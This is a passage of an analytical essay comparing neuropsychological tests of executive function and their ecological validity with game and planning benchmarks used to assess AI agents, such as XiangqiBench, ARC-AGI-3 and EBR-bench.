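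Their alternative, the Cognitive Bias Task, has 60 trials. In each trial, the person sees a simple shape and then picks whichever of two other shapes they like more. The shapes vary in five ways (form, colour, size, filled or outlined, one or two in the frame), which gives 2⁵ = 32 items. The score measures how much the first shape influences the choice, and no choice is better than another. Two control versions use the same shapes but have correct answers, because one asks which shape is more similar to the first and the other asks which is less similar.

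This makes it possible to add or remove a correct answer while keeping everything else the same. In a 2006 study, people addicted to heroin differed markedly from matched healthy people when choosing by preference, but not on the versions with correct answers. Podell and colleagues conclude that addiction particularly impairs agent-centred decisions. The study doesn't quite support that, because if no choice is better than another, an unusual pattern of choices shows a difference in style, not an impairment. Researchers would still have to show that the pattern goes with worse decisions in daily life.

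A clear win condition makes a task veridical in Goldberg's sense. Whether all three discs are on peg C doesn't depend on who moved them or what that person wanted. A player may have a choice of routes, but the rules already determine which result counts as good. In the Multiple Errands Test, the examiner also settles most of what counts as good, for example by deciding that the participant needs a brown loaf. By contrast, EVR could spend hours deciding where to have dinner, and no rule could have made his choice wrong. A test can therefore closely resemble daily life but leave out the part in which people decide what they want. The Cognitive Bias Task includes a simple version of that part, although choosing between geometric shapes resembles almost nothing that people do.

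Podell and colleagues probably distinguish too sharply between decisions that have a correct answer and decisions that depend on the person's preferences. No career or business partner is right for everyone, but a person can still choose badly by their own standards. EVR presumably wanted to avoid bankruptcy, so the decisions that led to it were bad by EVR's own standards.

### Whether resemblance guarantees prediction

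*The ecological validity of tests of executive function* (Burgess, Alderman and colleagues, 1998) studied 92 neurological patients and a comparison group of 216 people. The researchers took ten measures from six executive tests and asked relatives or carers to fill in a questionnaire about each patient's everyday problems. Every test predicted at least some of the problems. The problems fell into several groups, which different tests predicted to different degrees, so one test could not replace all six.

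In the same article they made the much stronger claim that a test is "inherently ecologically valid" if it is a "formalized version of real-world activity". If that is right, nobody would need to compare such a test's scores with daily life.

This argument has some merit. An examiner who watches a learner drive through traffic needs no theory about how the test relates to driving, because the test is a sample of driving. But turning an activity into a formal test usually changes it. Marcotte and colleagues point out that even the newer lifelike tests often take place in a clinic, with few distractions, and that examiners generally try to get a person's best performance. A test may also include the wrong task, such as writing a cheque when the person pays all their bills online.

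A test that closely resembles a daily task can predict performance on it less well than a test that doesn't. Marcotte and colleagues describe a study in which Ziemnik and Suchy (2019) counted people's pills every week to measure how accurately they took their medicine. A task of performing movements in sequence was better at identifying who managed their medicine accurately than a laboratory pillbox test, which closely resembles the real task.

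Yana Suchy's research group at the University of Utah has also examined what psychologists mean when they call a test ecologically valid. The group collected 90 articles, published between 1998 and 2022, about lifelike tests of executive functions. Only 28 defined the term. Of those definitions, 14 required both prediction and resemblance, ten only prediction, and four only resemblance. The group inferred the meaning in the other articles where it could. Counting both stated and inferred meanings, about a third of the articles used the term for prediction alone, and nearly as many used it for prediction together with resemblance. The rest used it for resemblance alone or for something else, such as agreement with other tests, or left its meaning unclear.

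Because "ecological validity" has two meanings, a reader can wrongly conclude that traditional tests can't predict daily functioning. These tests lack ecological validity in the sense that they don't look like daily life. The mistake is to then apply the other sense, in which a test that lacks ecological validity can't predict daily functioning. Alderman and colleagues mixed the two meanings when they defined the term as the ability to predict, but called their shopping test inherently valid because it resembled real activities.

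A second review from the group, *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024), examined 32 articles that claimed to have shown that a new lifelike test was ecologically valid. Only 19 based the claim on how well the test predicted everyday outcomes. The others relied on evidence such as feedback from participants, correlations with other tests, or differences between patients and healthy people. Such group differences are weak support because a test can separate patients from healthy people without indicating which patients will cope at home.

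Most of those 19 studies also had serious weaknesses. They relied on rating scales, had small samples, and didn't adjust for other influences on the results or for the number of comparisons. The last fault matters because a researcher who checks 20 independent correlations, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one. The tests that looked most natural tended to have the weakest research behind them.

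### A lifelike test against traditional ones

In *Six elements test vs D-KEFS*, Suchy, Mora and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches directly in 93 people aged 60 to 85 who lived independently. The lifelike test was a modified Six Elements Test, which allows ten minutes for six tasks. The traditional measure was a single score combining four timed tests from the D-KEFS battery, including trail making and verbal fluency.

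They measured daily functioning in three ways. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their own independence and did practical tasks in the laboratory, such as making change and finding a number in a phone book. Then, six days a week for three weeks, they did small assignments at home, such as paying a utility bill or cancelling a doctor's appointment. Each assignment had its own time window, which changed from day to day, so participants had to fit it around their other activities and remember it without help.

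| Measure of daily functioning | Association with the Six Elements Test | Extra variance explained by the traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Not significant | 9% |
| Practical tasks in the laboratory | Not significant | 25% |
| Three weeks of tasks at home | Significant | 12% |

After the researchers controlled for the traditional score, the Six Elements Test did not significantly improve predictions of any of the three measures of daily functioning. This was true even for the home assignments, which required the same kind of unprompted remembering that the test is supposed to measure. When the researchers examined the four traditional tests one at a time, nine of the twelve associations with daily functioning were still significant after controlling for the Six Elements score, so the traditional tests' advantage did not come only from combining them.

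The lifelike test may have been measuring the right thing too imprecisely. In earlier studies, people's scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.43 to 0.48 for the Six Elements Test, compared with 0.90 for the combined traditional score. Random error multiplies a test's correlation with any outcome by the square root of that figure. If both had a true correlation of 0.5 with daily functioning, researchers would observe about 0.34 for the Six Elements Test and 0.47 for the traditional score. The lifelike test would appear to explain about half as much variance, although it was just as relevant. Suchy and colleagues accept that this could account for their result. The explanation makes little difference to a clinician, who has only the observed scores.

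The sample is a more serious limitation. Most participants were healthy and well educated, and many scored close to the maximum on the Six Elements Test. When the researchers left out two people with mild impairments, the correlation between the test and the home tasks fell just short of significance. The study is therefore good evidence against using the test to assess healthy older people, but it provides little evidence about people with frontal damage. It also does not conflict with the 1991 cases, which are compatible with good prediction on average.

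### What stands in for daily life

The three measures of daily functioning in that study did not all agree. People who did better in the laboratory tended to report fewer problems on the questionnaire, but neither result was related to how well they did at home. The Six Elements Test was related to performance on the home tasks but not to the questionnaire results, so a researcher who had used only one of these two measures would have reached a conclusion about the test's connection with daily life that depended on which one they chose.

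The criterion problem is that researchers need a measure of daily life to find out whether a test predicts it, and every measure they have is imperfect. Marcotte and colleagues quote Goldstein's remark that tests and outcome measures are both "surrogates for actual abilities and behaviors".

Questionnaires are cheap and common, but depressed people tend to underrate themselves, and people with poor insight into their condition may overrate themselves. Poor insight is a particular problem after frontal damage, when a patient may convincingly describe coping well with daily life but not be coping. Relatives see more, but only in some situations, and an obvious symptom can mislead them. For example, if someone often struggles to find a word, the family may conclude that the person's memory is failing.

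Some studies have found that clinicians' ratings match test scores more closely than caregivers' reports do. Marcotte and colleagues suggest this may be because the clinician and the tester both see the patient in the same structured setting. Their assessments may therefore agree and still be wrong about what happens at home.

Official records avoid these biases but introduce others. A person may be out of work because there are no jobs nearby, or because working would cost them their disability income. Crashes are rare, and they depend on other drivers and on how far someone drives. Sensors in homes and cars can record what people actually do, but researchers are still working out how to interpret the data.

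A weak correlation between a test and a questionnaire could therefore result from problems with either one. *Assessment of executive functions in school-aged children* describes the ecological validity of the tests as very low or absent because they agree so poorly with ratings of everyday behaviour. But the same article cites a meta-analysis which found that most executive tests and ratings measure different things. If so, we should expect poor agreement, and it doesn't show which of them is closer to daily life.

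The home assignments in the study by Suchy and colleagues are probably the best of these measures, because they recorded what people did over three weeks among their usual distractions. Even so, the researchers chose the assignments and paid $4 for each one. Part of the case for treating them as daily life is another judgement of resemblance, in which 91 percent of the participants who gave feedback said the assignments were similar to things they normally did.

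Suchy's group recommends that researchers compare a test with several outcomes, account for other influences such as age, and check whether it adds anything to the tests clinicians already have. They would also replace the term "ecological validity" with "criterion validity", which means only that scores are associated with a stated outcome. On this view, a task's resemblance to daily life is a reason to test whether it predicts daily life, but doesn't show that it does. A task without that resemblance may still be predictive, so researchers have to check both a tower puzzle and a shopping trip against real outcomes.

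## Whether the comparison with patients holds for AI systems

Someone who distrusts game scores because of patients like EVR is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. A structured test supplies control that daily life does not. The rules or the examiner set the goal, limit the options and announce the end.
2. Some patients lack exactly this control, so they pass structured tests and fail at everyday errands.
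3. An AI agent in a closed game receives the same control from the rules.

An agent with a high game score may still have the same deficit as the patients. This is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't require AI models to resemble brain-injured people in general. It requires only that a model, like a patient, could plan well when control is supplied from outside and badly when it isn't.

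### What the patients establish

The second premise has some support, since an occasional sound was enough to help patients manage several tasks. But it isn't true of everyone who fails the errands, because some fail through poor memory or difficulty getting started.

The patients show that a high score on a structured test doesn't guarantee everyday competence, but such scores may still predict competence across a population. Suppose 100 people take a tower test. Of the 90 who pass, 81 (90 percent) cope well at home. Of the ten who fail, three (30 percent) cope well. The test is a useful predictor for this group, even though a neurologist could publish a striking case study of any of the nine people who passed but don't cope well.

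Single cases matter more to someone assessing AI than to most clinicians. A company can run many copies of one model, and if that model performs poorly without supplied control, the copies will share the weakness. An assessor can also test the same model with and without the control, starting afresh each time, which a psychologist can't do with a patient who remembers the first attempt.

### How much control a game supplies

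The third premise is true of most planning benchmarks. In a tower puzzle, the agent gets the goal and the legal moves, and has no other task. The scaffold prompts the agent for a move at every turn, much as an examiner prompts a patient for each answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro won far fewer of the *DiG-bench* games when it had to discover the rules and win conditions for itself. But having to discover the rules also makes a game harder, so this result doesn't prove that the model lacks a separate faculty of control.

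*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that models need a memory for past episodes, suggests why ordinary tests might not reveal a lack of control. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. According to the paper, a model working within that window has little need to switch between tasks or hold back irrelevant ones. The need should become evident when the work no longer fits in the window, as in a year-long project divided into daily tasks. This is a prediction, and the paper has no experiment to support it. If it is right, a game that fits within one window can't expose a lack of control.

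*Beyond Prompts* (2024) gave an early sign that models have trouble switching between tasks. It tested them in conversations that moved back and forth between several tasks. The models of the time generally did well on single tasks but struggled when the same tasks were interleaved. The setup resembles the Six Elements Test, with the important difference that the conversation determined when the models switched, whereas a person taking the Six Elements Test has to decide when to leave each task.

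### A damaged brain and a trained model

The comparison with patients is a poor explanation of how models fail. A patient's test performance and daily functioning presumably went together before the injury about as well as they do in other people, which is why the gap afterwards is surprising. A language model has no such history, so we have no grounds to assume that one that solves tower puzzles can also organise a day's work. Nor can we use knowledge of the frontal lobes to predict which abilities it will lack. The comparison is still useful as a warning, because we usually trust these tests on the assumption that performance and daily functioning go together, and that assumption is unsupported for models too. Some models have also shown the reverse pattern, failing simple games while completing long software tasks.

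Training causes another difference. Many patients first meet a tower puzzle in the clinic, but a model may have read the solution many times. An early study, *Artificial Neuropsychology* (Vazquez, 2023), gave two versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five programmers the three-disc Tower of Hanoi and a disguised variant. In the variant, a crane moves three water filters, weighing 1, 2 and 3 units, between holes in the ground. The heaviest must end up at the bottom of the third hole, and a filter breaks the one beneath it only if it is more than twice as heavy.

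The medium filter can therefore rest on the small one, which the Tower of Hanoi forbids, and the shortest full solution has five moves instead of seven. With letters for the holes of the small, medium and large filter in that order, it runs:

AAA → BAA → BBA → BBC → BCC → CCC

All three models gave answers of the minimum length for the familiar puzzle, although the oldest sometimes broke the rules. On the variant, the models' average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.62, where 1 is the best possible solution, and the programmers averaged 0.94. GPT-4 scored 0 when given a hint that this was not the Tower of Hanoi. The results were preliminary and the models are long out of date, but the gap suggests that the models were partly recalling the familiar solution.

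Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a different paper from the one on memory, make a more general objection to giving models human tests. Psychologists calibrate a test on a defined population, and its scores may not mean the same thing outside that population. If someone put a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and it showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. They write the answer to test item i as

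Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait that the test should measure, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects it, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. Comparing two groups on the trait requires measurement invariance, which means that the same level of the trait leads to the same pattern of answers in both. Suppose λ for a tower puzzle is high in people, who have to plan, but close to zero in a model that remembers the solution. The same score then means different things.

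*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the human categories also apply to AI models. It gave 54 open models text versions of 13 human tests, sorted into five groups by the faculty they target, such as working memory (holding and using information in the mind) and cognitive control. If the groups describe real abilities of the models, a model's scores on the other tests in a group should help to predict its score on the remaining one. Adding those scores to a measure of general performance reduced the prediction error by only 3 percent. About 15 percent of random groupings did at least as well, so the improvement could be due to chance. The method could probably have detected groups as strong as those in people, because it distinguished simulated groups of that strength from random ones in 97 of 100 trials.

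When a patient scores poorly on several tests of one faculty, a clinician can infer that the patient has a problem with it. Hou and colleagues' result gives little support for making the same inference about a model. However, a test can make useful predictions even when nobody is sure what it measures, as Part B of the Trail Making Test does for some people. A tower score might also predict how well an agent does its work, but showing this would require data on that work.

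### Executive-function tests given to language models

If language models had the same profile as EVR, they would do well on structured tests of executive functions, but many older models did badly. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), using 30 versions of the prompts.

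The models had excellent memories by human standards. They could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. Repeating 15 digits backwards was much harder, with accuracy ranging from zero to 83 percent, but people typically manage only five.

On card sorting, the six models were right 12 to 32 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for healthy adults and about 33 percent for choosing one of the three possible rules at random. In a person, scores as low as the models' would be consistent with clinical impairment, but the models made different mistakes. People's most common error is to keep using a rule after it has changed. The models seldom did this because they had rarely settled on the right rule before it changed.

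The models also did poorly at ignoring distractions. In the flanker task, the player responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores its neighbours. When the neighbours called for a different response, the models were right 40 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 96 percent for people. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped much more on this task than on card sorting, and raised one Llama model's accuracy from 47 to 91 percent.

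Suketu Patel and colleagues found a similar weakness using the Stroop test, as PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* describes. When the words and ink colours did not match, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly in a list of five words but only 15 percent in a list of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown a list of ten words without any instructions, recognised the test but got three colours wrong. This looks like the frontal patients' "knowing-doing dissociation", but it appeared in a highly structured test, whereas the patients' difficulties are most striking outside such tests.

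Some of these weaknesses shrink in larger models. In the text version that Hou and colleagues used, conflict between word and colour lowered the models' accuracy by 37 percentage points on average and people's by only five. Among the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more that answered without extended reasoning, the difference from people was small enough to be due to chance.

Newer models did better still on NeuroCognition, a benchmark that Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, built from three human tests. They gave it to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in text and picture versions. One test is Raven's matrices, in which the player works out the missing part of a pattern. In the spatial working memory test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one.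 The score is

(tokens found ÷ tokens hidden) × (1 − avoidable errors ÷ valid guesses)

A player who finds six of eight tokens and makes four avoidable errors in 40 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. The third test is card sorting, where the player must sort five cards in a row correctly before the rule changes. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses needed, so a player who needs eight guesses scores 0.63.

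On the text versions, the best models matched or exceeded the small group of people tested. They did best on card sorting, where older models had scored at about chance. The two studies used different procedures, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the change is probably due mainly to better models. A gap in one generation of models may therefore close in the next, which limits the comparison with a lasting brain injury.

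The models did worse with pictures, and their difficulties differed from people's. In the box test, people mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, and scored close to the maximum when they could see the history. The models always had the history but often failed to use it. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when a text description accompanied them, although the text added no information about the boxes. Across the benchmark, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were as similar to people in which conditions they found hard as people were to one another.

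All these tests still specify what kind of response the player should give and when. A good score therefore shows that a model can reason, remember or change its approach when given that structure, but not how well it would manage without it.

### Control supplied by a scaffold

Patients lose the support of a rehabilitation ward's routine when they go home, but an agent can keep its scaffold throughout its work. The scaffold can repeat the goal, keep a list of unfinished tasks and block actions that break a rule. An agent with poor control of its own might therefore do well in real work if engineers have built enough control into its scaffold.

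*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested how agents inside a scaffold cope with an unannounced change. Four models handled scheduling requests using three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group could change up to three times over as many as 90 turns. The tools' descriptions stayed the same, so the agent could detect a change only from failed calls.

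Ye measured the share of calls that went to the working group after each change, s, and multiplied the shares:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

An agent that sends 80 percent of its calls to the right group after one change and 50 percent after the next scores 0.4. But an agent can do good work and still score low. When a group that had never worked before became the only working one, GPT-5.5 sent just a quarter of its calls there but completed 87 percent of the turns, because it tried the working tools alongside the others. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which often left out the working group, completed 39 percent.

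Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Average Φ, ordinary prompt | Average Φ, added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Two sentences of advice gave GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro most of the control they had lacked, but barely helped the two less capable models. De Langis and colleagues gave older models much the same advice for card sorting, and none got more than 53 percent of the cards right. Haznitrama and colleagues tried automatic notes that restated the current situation at every turn. The notes made no reliable difference in the box test, and their benefit on the hardest picture version of card sorting fell just short of statistical significance. Outside structure seems to help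 most when a model is capable enough to use it, which fits Starace's finding that the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold on harder questions.

Ye's instruction also describes almost exactly how to solve the test. An engineer can write such an instruction only after foreseeing the problem, and open-ended work regularly produces problems that nobody foresaw. Small differences in wording also matter. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 used all five groups of cloud-storage tools when they were described as parts of one service, but only about one group per turn when they were described as rival providers. This makes it hard to call flexibility a fixed trait of a model.

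### The lack of an errands test for models

None of these studies compares a model's scores with its performance in real work. Ye's agents used simulated tools, and a program decided whether each turn succeeded. Haznitrama and colleagues call their outside measures real-world tasks, but they are other benchmarks. Their factor analysis of 156 models found that scores on ten standard benchmarks largely rise and fall together, but it did not include their own three tests.

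The three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with an average of 11 benchmarks, but with only ten models, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. Card sorting had a correlation of just 0.24 with a task-switching benchmark, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true relationship could be strong or even negative.

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared cognitive tests with question-answering benchmarks and with dialogue games such as Taboo across a small set of open models. Planning scores were more closely related to the question-answering benchmarks, and working memory scores to the games. De Langis and colleagues report no association between memory capacity and scores on problem-solving benchmarks. Both studies compared test results only with results on other tests.

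The best precedent for properly checking whether planning benchmarks predict real-world capability is a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, described by Sühr and colleagues. It compared models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in other tasks. The rankings did not match well enough to support using the tests on models. The same method would work for planning if researchers compared models' benchmark scores with their performance in real jobs.

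These studies also don't include an equivalent of the Multiple Errands Test. Such a test would give an agent several small jobs, a few rules and a deadline, with no cue for when to switch jobs. Observers could count the same kinds of error as they do with patients. The agent would also solve tower puzzles and repeat the errands with a scaffold that issued occasional reminders of the overall goal. An agent that did well on the tower puzzles, badly on the errands and much better on the errands with reminders would show the pattern the argument from patients predicts. If the reminders made no difference, the errands might simply be harder than the tower puzzles.

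## How AI systems fare as games give less structure

If AI models are like the patients who pass structured tests but fail at everyday errands, their scores should fall as games provide less of the structure that comes with a win condition. This prediction is easy to test because designers can remove some of that structure and still have a program keep score.

The results are harder to interpret than they look, because hiding a game's goal also makes the game more difficult. Scores also rose so quickly during 2026 that the date of a test often affects the score more than the kind of game does.

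### Puzzles that state everything

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether language models can write valid plans for classical planning problems, many of them from Blocksworld. Suppose block C stands on block A, block B stands on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first achieves half the goal but leaves A under both other blocks. The player has to move C to the table, then put B on C and A on B. Some 2026 models solve nearly all the Blocksworld problems in PlanBench. AI textbooks have used the puzzle for decades, so familiarity may explain part of their success.

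In Sokoban, the player can push a box but not pull it, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there. Monti and colleagues point out that every map needs its own solution, whereas the Tower of Hanoi has a repeating pattern. They cite earlier tests in which OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview solved 10 to 12 percent of Sokoban puzzles on its own and about 43 percent when working with a conventional planning program.

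The corridor puzzles are scored more strictly than the ordinary game. A model sees the map once and has to write out every move without seeing the result of any of them. The answer counts only if it matches the shortest solution exactly. If the solution is 40 moves to the right, a model that writes 39 gets 39/40 on a second, more lenient measure, but a model that writes 41 gets zero on both. In a game played move by move, the model that wrote 41 would have won on its 40th move, and the game would have ended there. The test therefore lacks readable progress and a signal that the task is over, two of the five supports that a win condition usually brings, even though the corridor looks highly structured.

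Monti and colleagues also let models describe the puzzle to a planning program, which can find the shortest solution if given a correct description. Results improved only modestly. This fits their explanation that models lose count of the squares, because a planner given a corridor of the wrong length will solve the wrong puzzle. They suspect a limit in the models' architecture that extra thinking time might not overcome. Three models from 2025 are weak evidence for such a general claim, and newer models' scores in harder games count against it.

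### An opponent who replies

In Sokoban nothing moves unless the player moves it, but against an opponent, a plan needs an answer to every possible reply. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) studied this difference using xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They collected 119 endgames, nearly all from one classical treatise, in which Red moves first and can force checkmate whatever Black does. They confirmed each one by computer search and again by hand.

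In the XiangqiBench benchmark, a language model plays Red against a strong xiangqi program. The model wins only by delivering checkmate or leaving Black without a legal move. It loses if Black checkmates first, if it resigns, if it makes more than three illegal moves in a row, or if 40 moves pass, counting both sides. It gets no credit for good moves alone. In the main version, the model sees the board and a list of legal moves after every turn, so it has all the support a tower puzzle provides. It can also try out a sequence of moves on a copy of the board, though it has to guess Black's replies.

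Twelve models played each of the 119 endgames three times in each of two versions, for a total of 8,568 games. The table gives results from the main version. The "right" first move is the one the computer search preferred, although other first moves may also win in some endgames.

| | Right first move | Games won | Endgames won at least once | Endgames won all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.1% | 22.1% | 46 of 119 | 7 of 119 |
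| GPT-5.5 | 42.9% | 9.0% | 21 of 119 | 3 of 119 |
| Average of all twelve | 26.1% | 4.2% | – | – |

Models rarely won without the correct first move, but finding it was far from enough. They won 13.9 percent of the games they began with it and 0.8 percent of the others. Errors compound here as they do in the corridor puzzles. The typical endgame takes nine moves, five by Red and four by Black, and a player who found the right move 80 percent of the time would find all five of Red's moves only 33 percent of the time. The models' win rate fell similarly as checkmate got further away, from 11.1 percent when it was five moves away to 1.8 percent when it was eleven.

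A test that scored only the first move would have overestimated the win rates of the two best models, Gemini and GPT-5.5, by a factor of two to five. It would also have missed the gap between them, since they did nearly equally well on first moves but Gemini won more than twice as many games. Single-move tests can therefore mislead even when they are used only to compare models.

Reliability was poor too. Chai and colleagues report that Gemini won 38.7 percent of endgames at least once in three tries (pass@3), but only 5.9 percent all three times (pass^3). Which figure matters for work depends on how much harm a failure does. A programmer who can test each attempt needs only one success, but a customer-service agent can do harm with a single failure, such as refunding the wrong person.

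Errors in looking ahead explain some of the models' losses. The models tried out lines of moves before playing, and 32.3 percent of these trial lines stopped at an illegal move. Where Chai and colleagues could compare a trial line with the real game, Black's reply differed from the predicted one 49.3 percent of the time. Looking ahead more often didn't help by itself. Trial lines made up 45 percent of Gemini's actions and 44 percent of DeepSeek V3.2's, but DeepSeek won only 0.3 percent of its games.

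The other version of the benchmark showed the board only at the start, and the average win rate fell from 4.2 to 1.8 percent. The two versions also had different instructions and gave different feedback, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models lost track of the position. Chai and colleagues tested this on endgames that the two strongest models had already solved, keeping the original instructions but removing the board updates and the extra commands. GPT-5.5 won 38.1 percent of these games, compared with 39.7 percent in the full setup and 9.5 percent in the restricted version. Gemini fell from 48.3 to 41.7 percent, still well above its 20.0 percent in the restricted version. Most of the drop that seemed to come from not seeing the board therefore came from something else in the setup. Anyone who compares structured and less structured games risks mistaking the effect of other differences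 for the effect of structure.

The win rates may already be out of date, because all twelve models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The point about marking single moves doesn't depend on the models.

### A goal that the player has to find

ARC-AGI-3 hides even the goal from the player. It comes from ARC Prize, an organisation whose benchmarks measure how efficiently an AI system can pick up new skills, and consists of small, abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the actions do, infer what counts as winning, and then plan. A program still checks whether the player has met the win condition.

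ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success on ARC-AGI-3. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before launch, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is 30 actions, an agent that finishes in 15 is more efficient than the baseline and one that finishes in 60 is less efficient. If only completion counted, both agents would score the same, and a program could score well by trying every combination until something worked. A low score can therefore mean that an agent left levels unfinished or that it finished them inefficiently.

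People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but leading AI models scored below 1 percent in the months after its launch in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and draws on 160 replays that show each action next to the model's reasoning.

ARC Prize later found an almost binary pattern, in which a frontier model that understands how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. So the models mostly failed at working out what the game was, and much less at carrying out a plan once they knew. This differed from what ARC Prize had expected before the launch, which was that models would keep needing more actions than people even in games the models could solve. In *DiG-bench*, too, knowing the rules made most of the difference.

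Six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with one that uses features OpenAI built for its own models. The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

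| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with OpenAI's features but mattered a great deal without them, although low effort oddly did worse than none. Astra could evidently work out the games, but having to fit everything it had learned into visible notes probably held it back in the standard scaffold.

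OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 percent figure. Many people compared it with the 7.8 percent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard scaffold, or harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and says that TNW's own launch coverage made it too. The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 percent, which is still a very large rise.

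Both scaffolds are defensible. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage with the minimal one, and a shared scaffold makes companies' models comparable. But OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* notes that commercial developers fit the scaffold to each model, so the score with OpenAI's features is probably more relevant for predicting what an agent will do in use. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

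At maximum effort with OpenAI's features, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. Its notes partly explain how. It invented a compact notation for each game, in which one line could record the player's position, direction and what they were carrying, and another could list the next three changes to a mechanism in order. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added the rules of combat and a model of the guards' patrols, then wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. The people who set the baseline had no such tools, so that trial can't be used to compare human and machine efficiency.

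The best models of April failed when the goal was hidden, but the best model of September was barely affected, so the simple form of the prediction from patients fails here. However, ARC Prize itself warns that the games are tightly bounded, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Each ARC-AGI-3 game has a goal to find and confirms when the player has reached it. The models that organised an event in San Francisco had to decide for themselves what sort of event was worth holding, and they couldn't have found a correct answer by exploring the city.

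### Learning from one attempt to the next

People learn much of what they know about their jobs by doing them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built EBR-bench to test whether AI systems can do the same. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game played mostly with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it needs little spatial reasoning. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play through the part that Epoch uses.

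Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the benchmark's current rules. A player can complete up to 21 objectives and has to discover what they are. An agent normally plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two playthroughs. It knows that only those two count. It has the rulebook throughout, but once the scaffold condenses the record of play, the agent's own notes are the only reliable way to keep specific lessons.

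At first, AI systems did not improve with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over up to 30 playthroughs. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

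The tactical problem was a rule called fatigue. When something in the wilderness harms the player, cards move from the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Experts deal with threats before they pursue objectives and lose about 0.6 cards a round this way. Random play loses 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. If f is the fatigue per round, Epoch's figures for the length of a day fit the formula

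rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + f)

for a deck of 24 cards that also loses one card a round in ordinary play. An expert gets 15 rounds, a random player 5.3 and the two models 7.7. The models had about half as much time as the expert to achieve anything, and practice didn't teach them to protect it.

The models also explored too little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck might score twice as high as the weakest. Epoch roughly classifies decks into 32 kinds (4 × 4 × 2). Although most playthroughs were practice, each model used the same kind of deck in at least half of its playthroughs, and some never tried another. This looks somewhat like the behavior of the patients who never left the first of their six tasks.

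The models' tendency not to explore can't have been the whole problem, because they still struggled when told what to do. When Epoch gave them a guide with an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch later wrote a more specific guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, which helped more.

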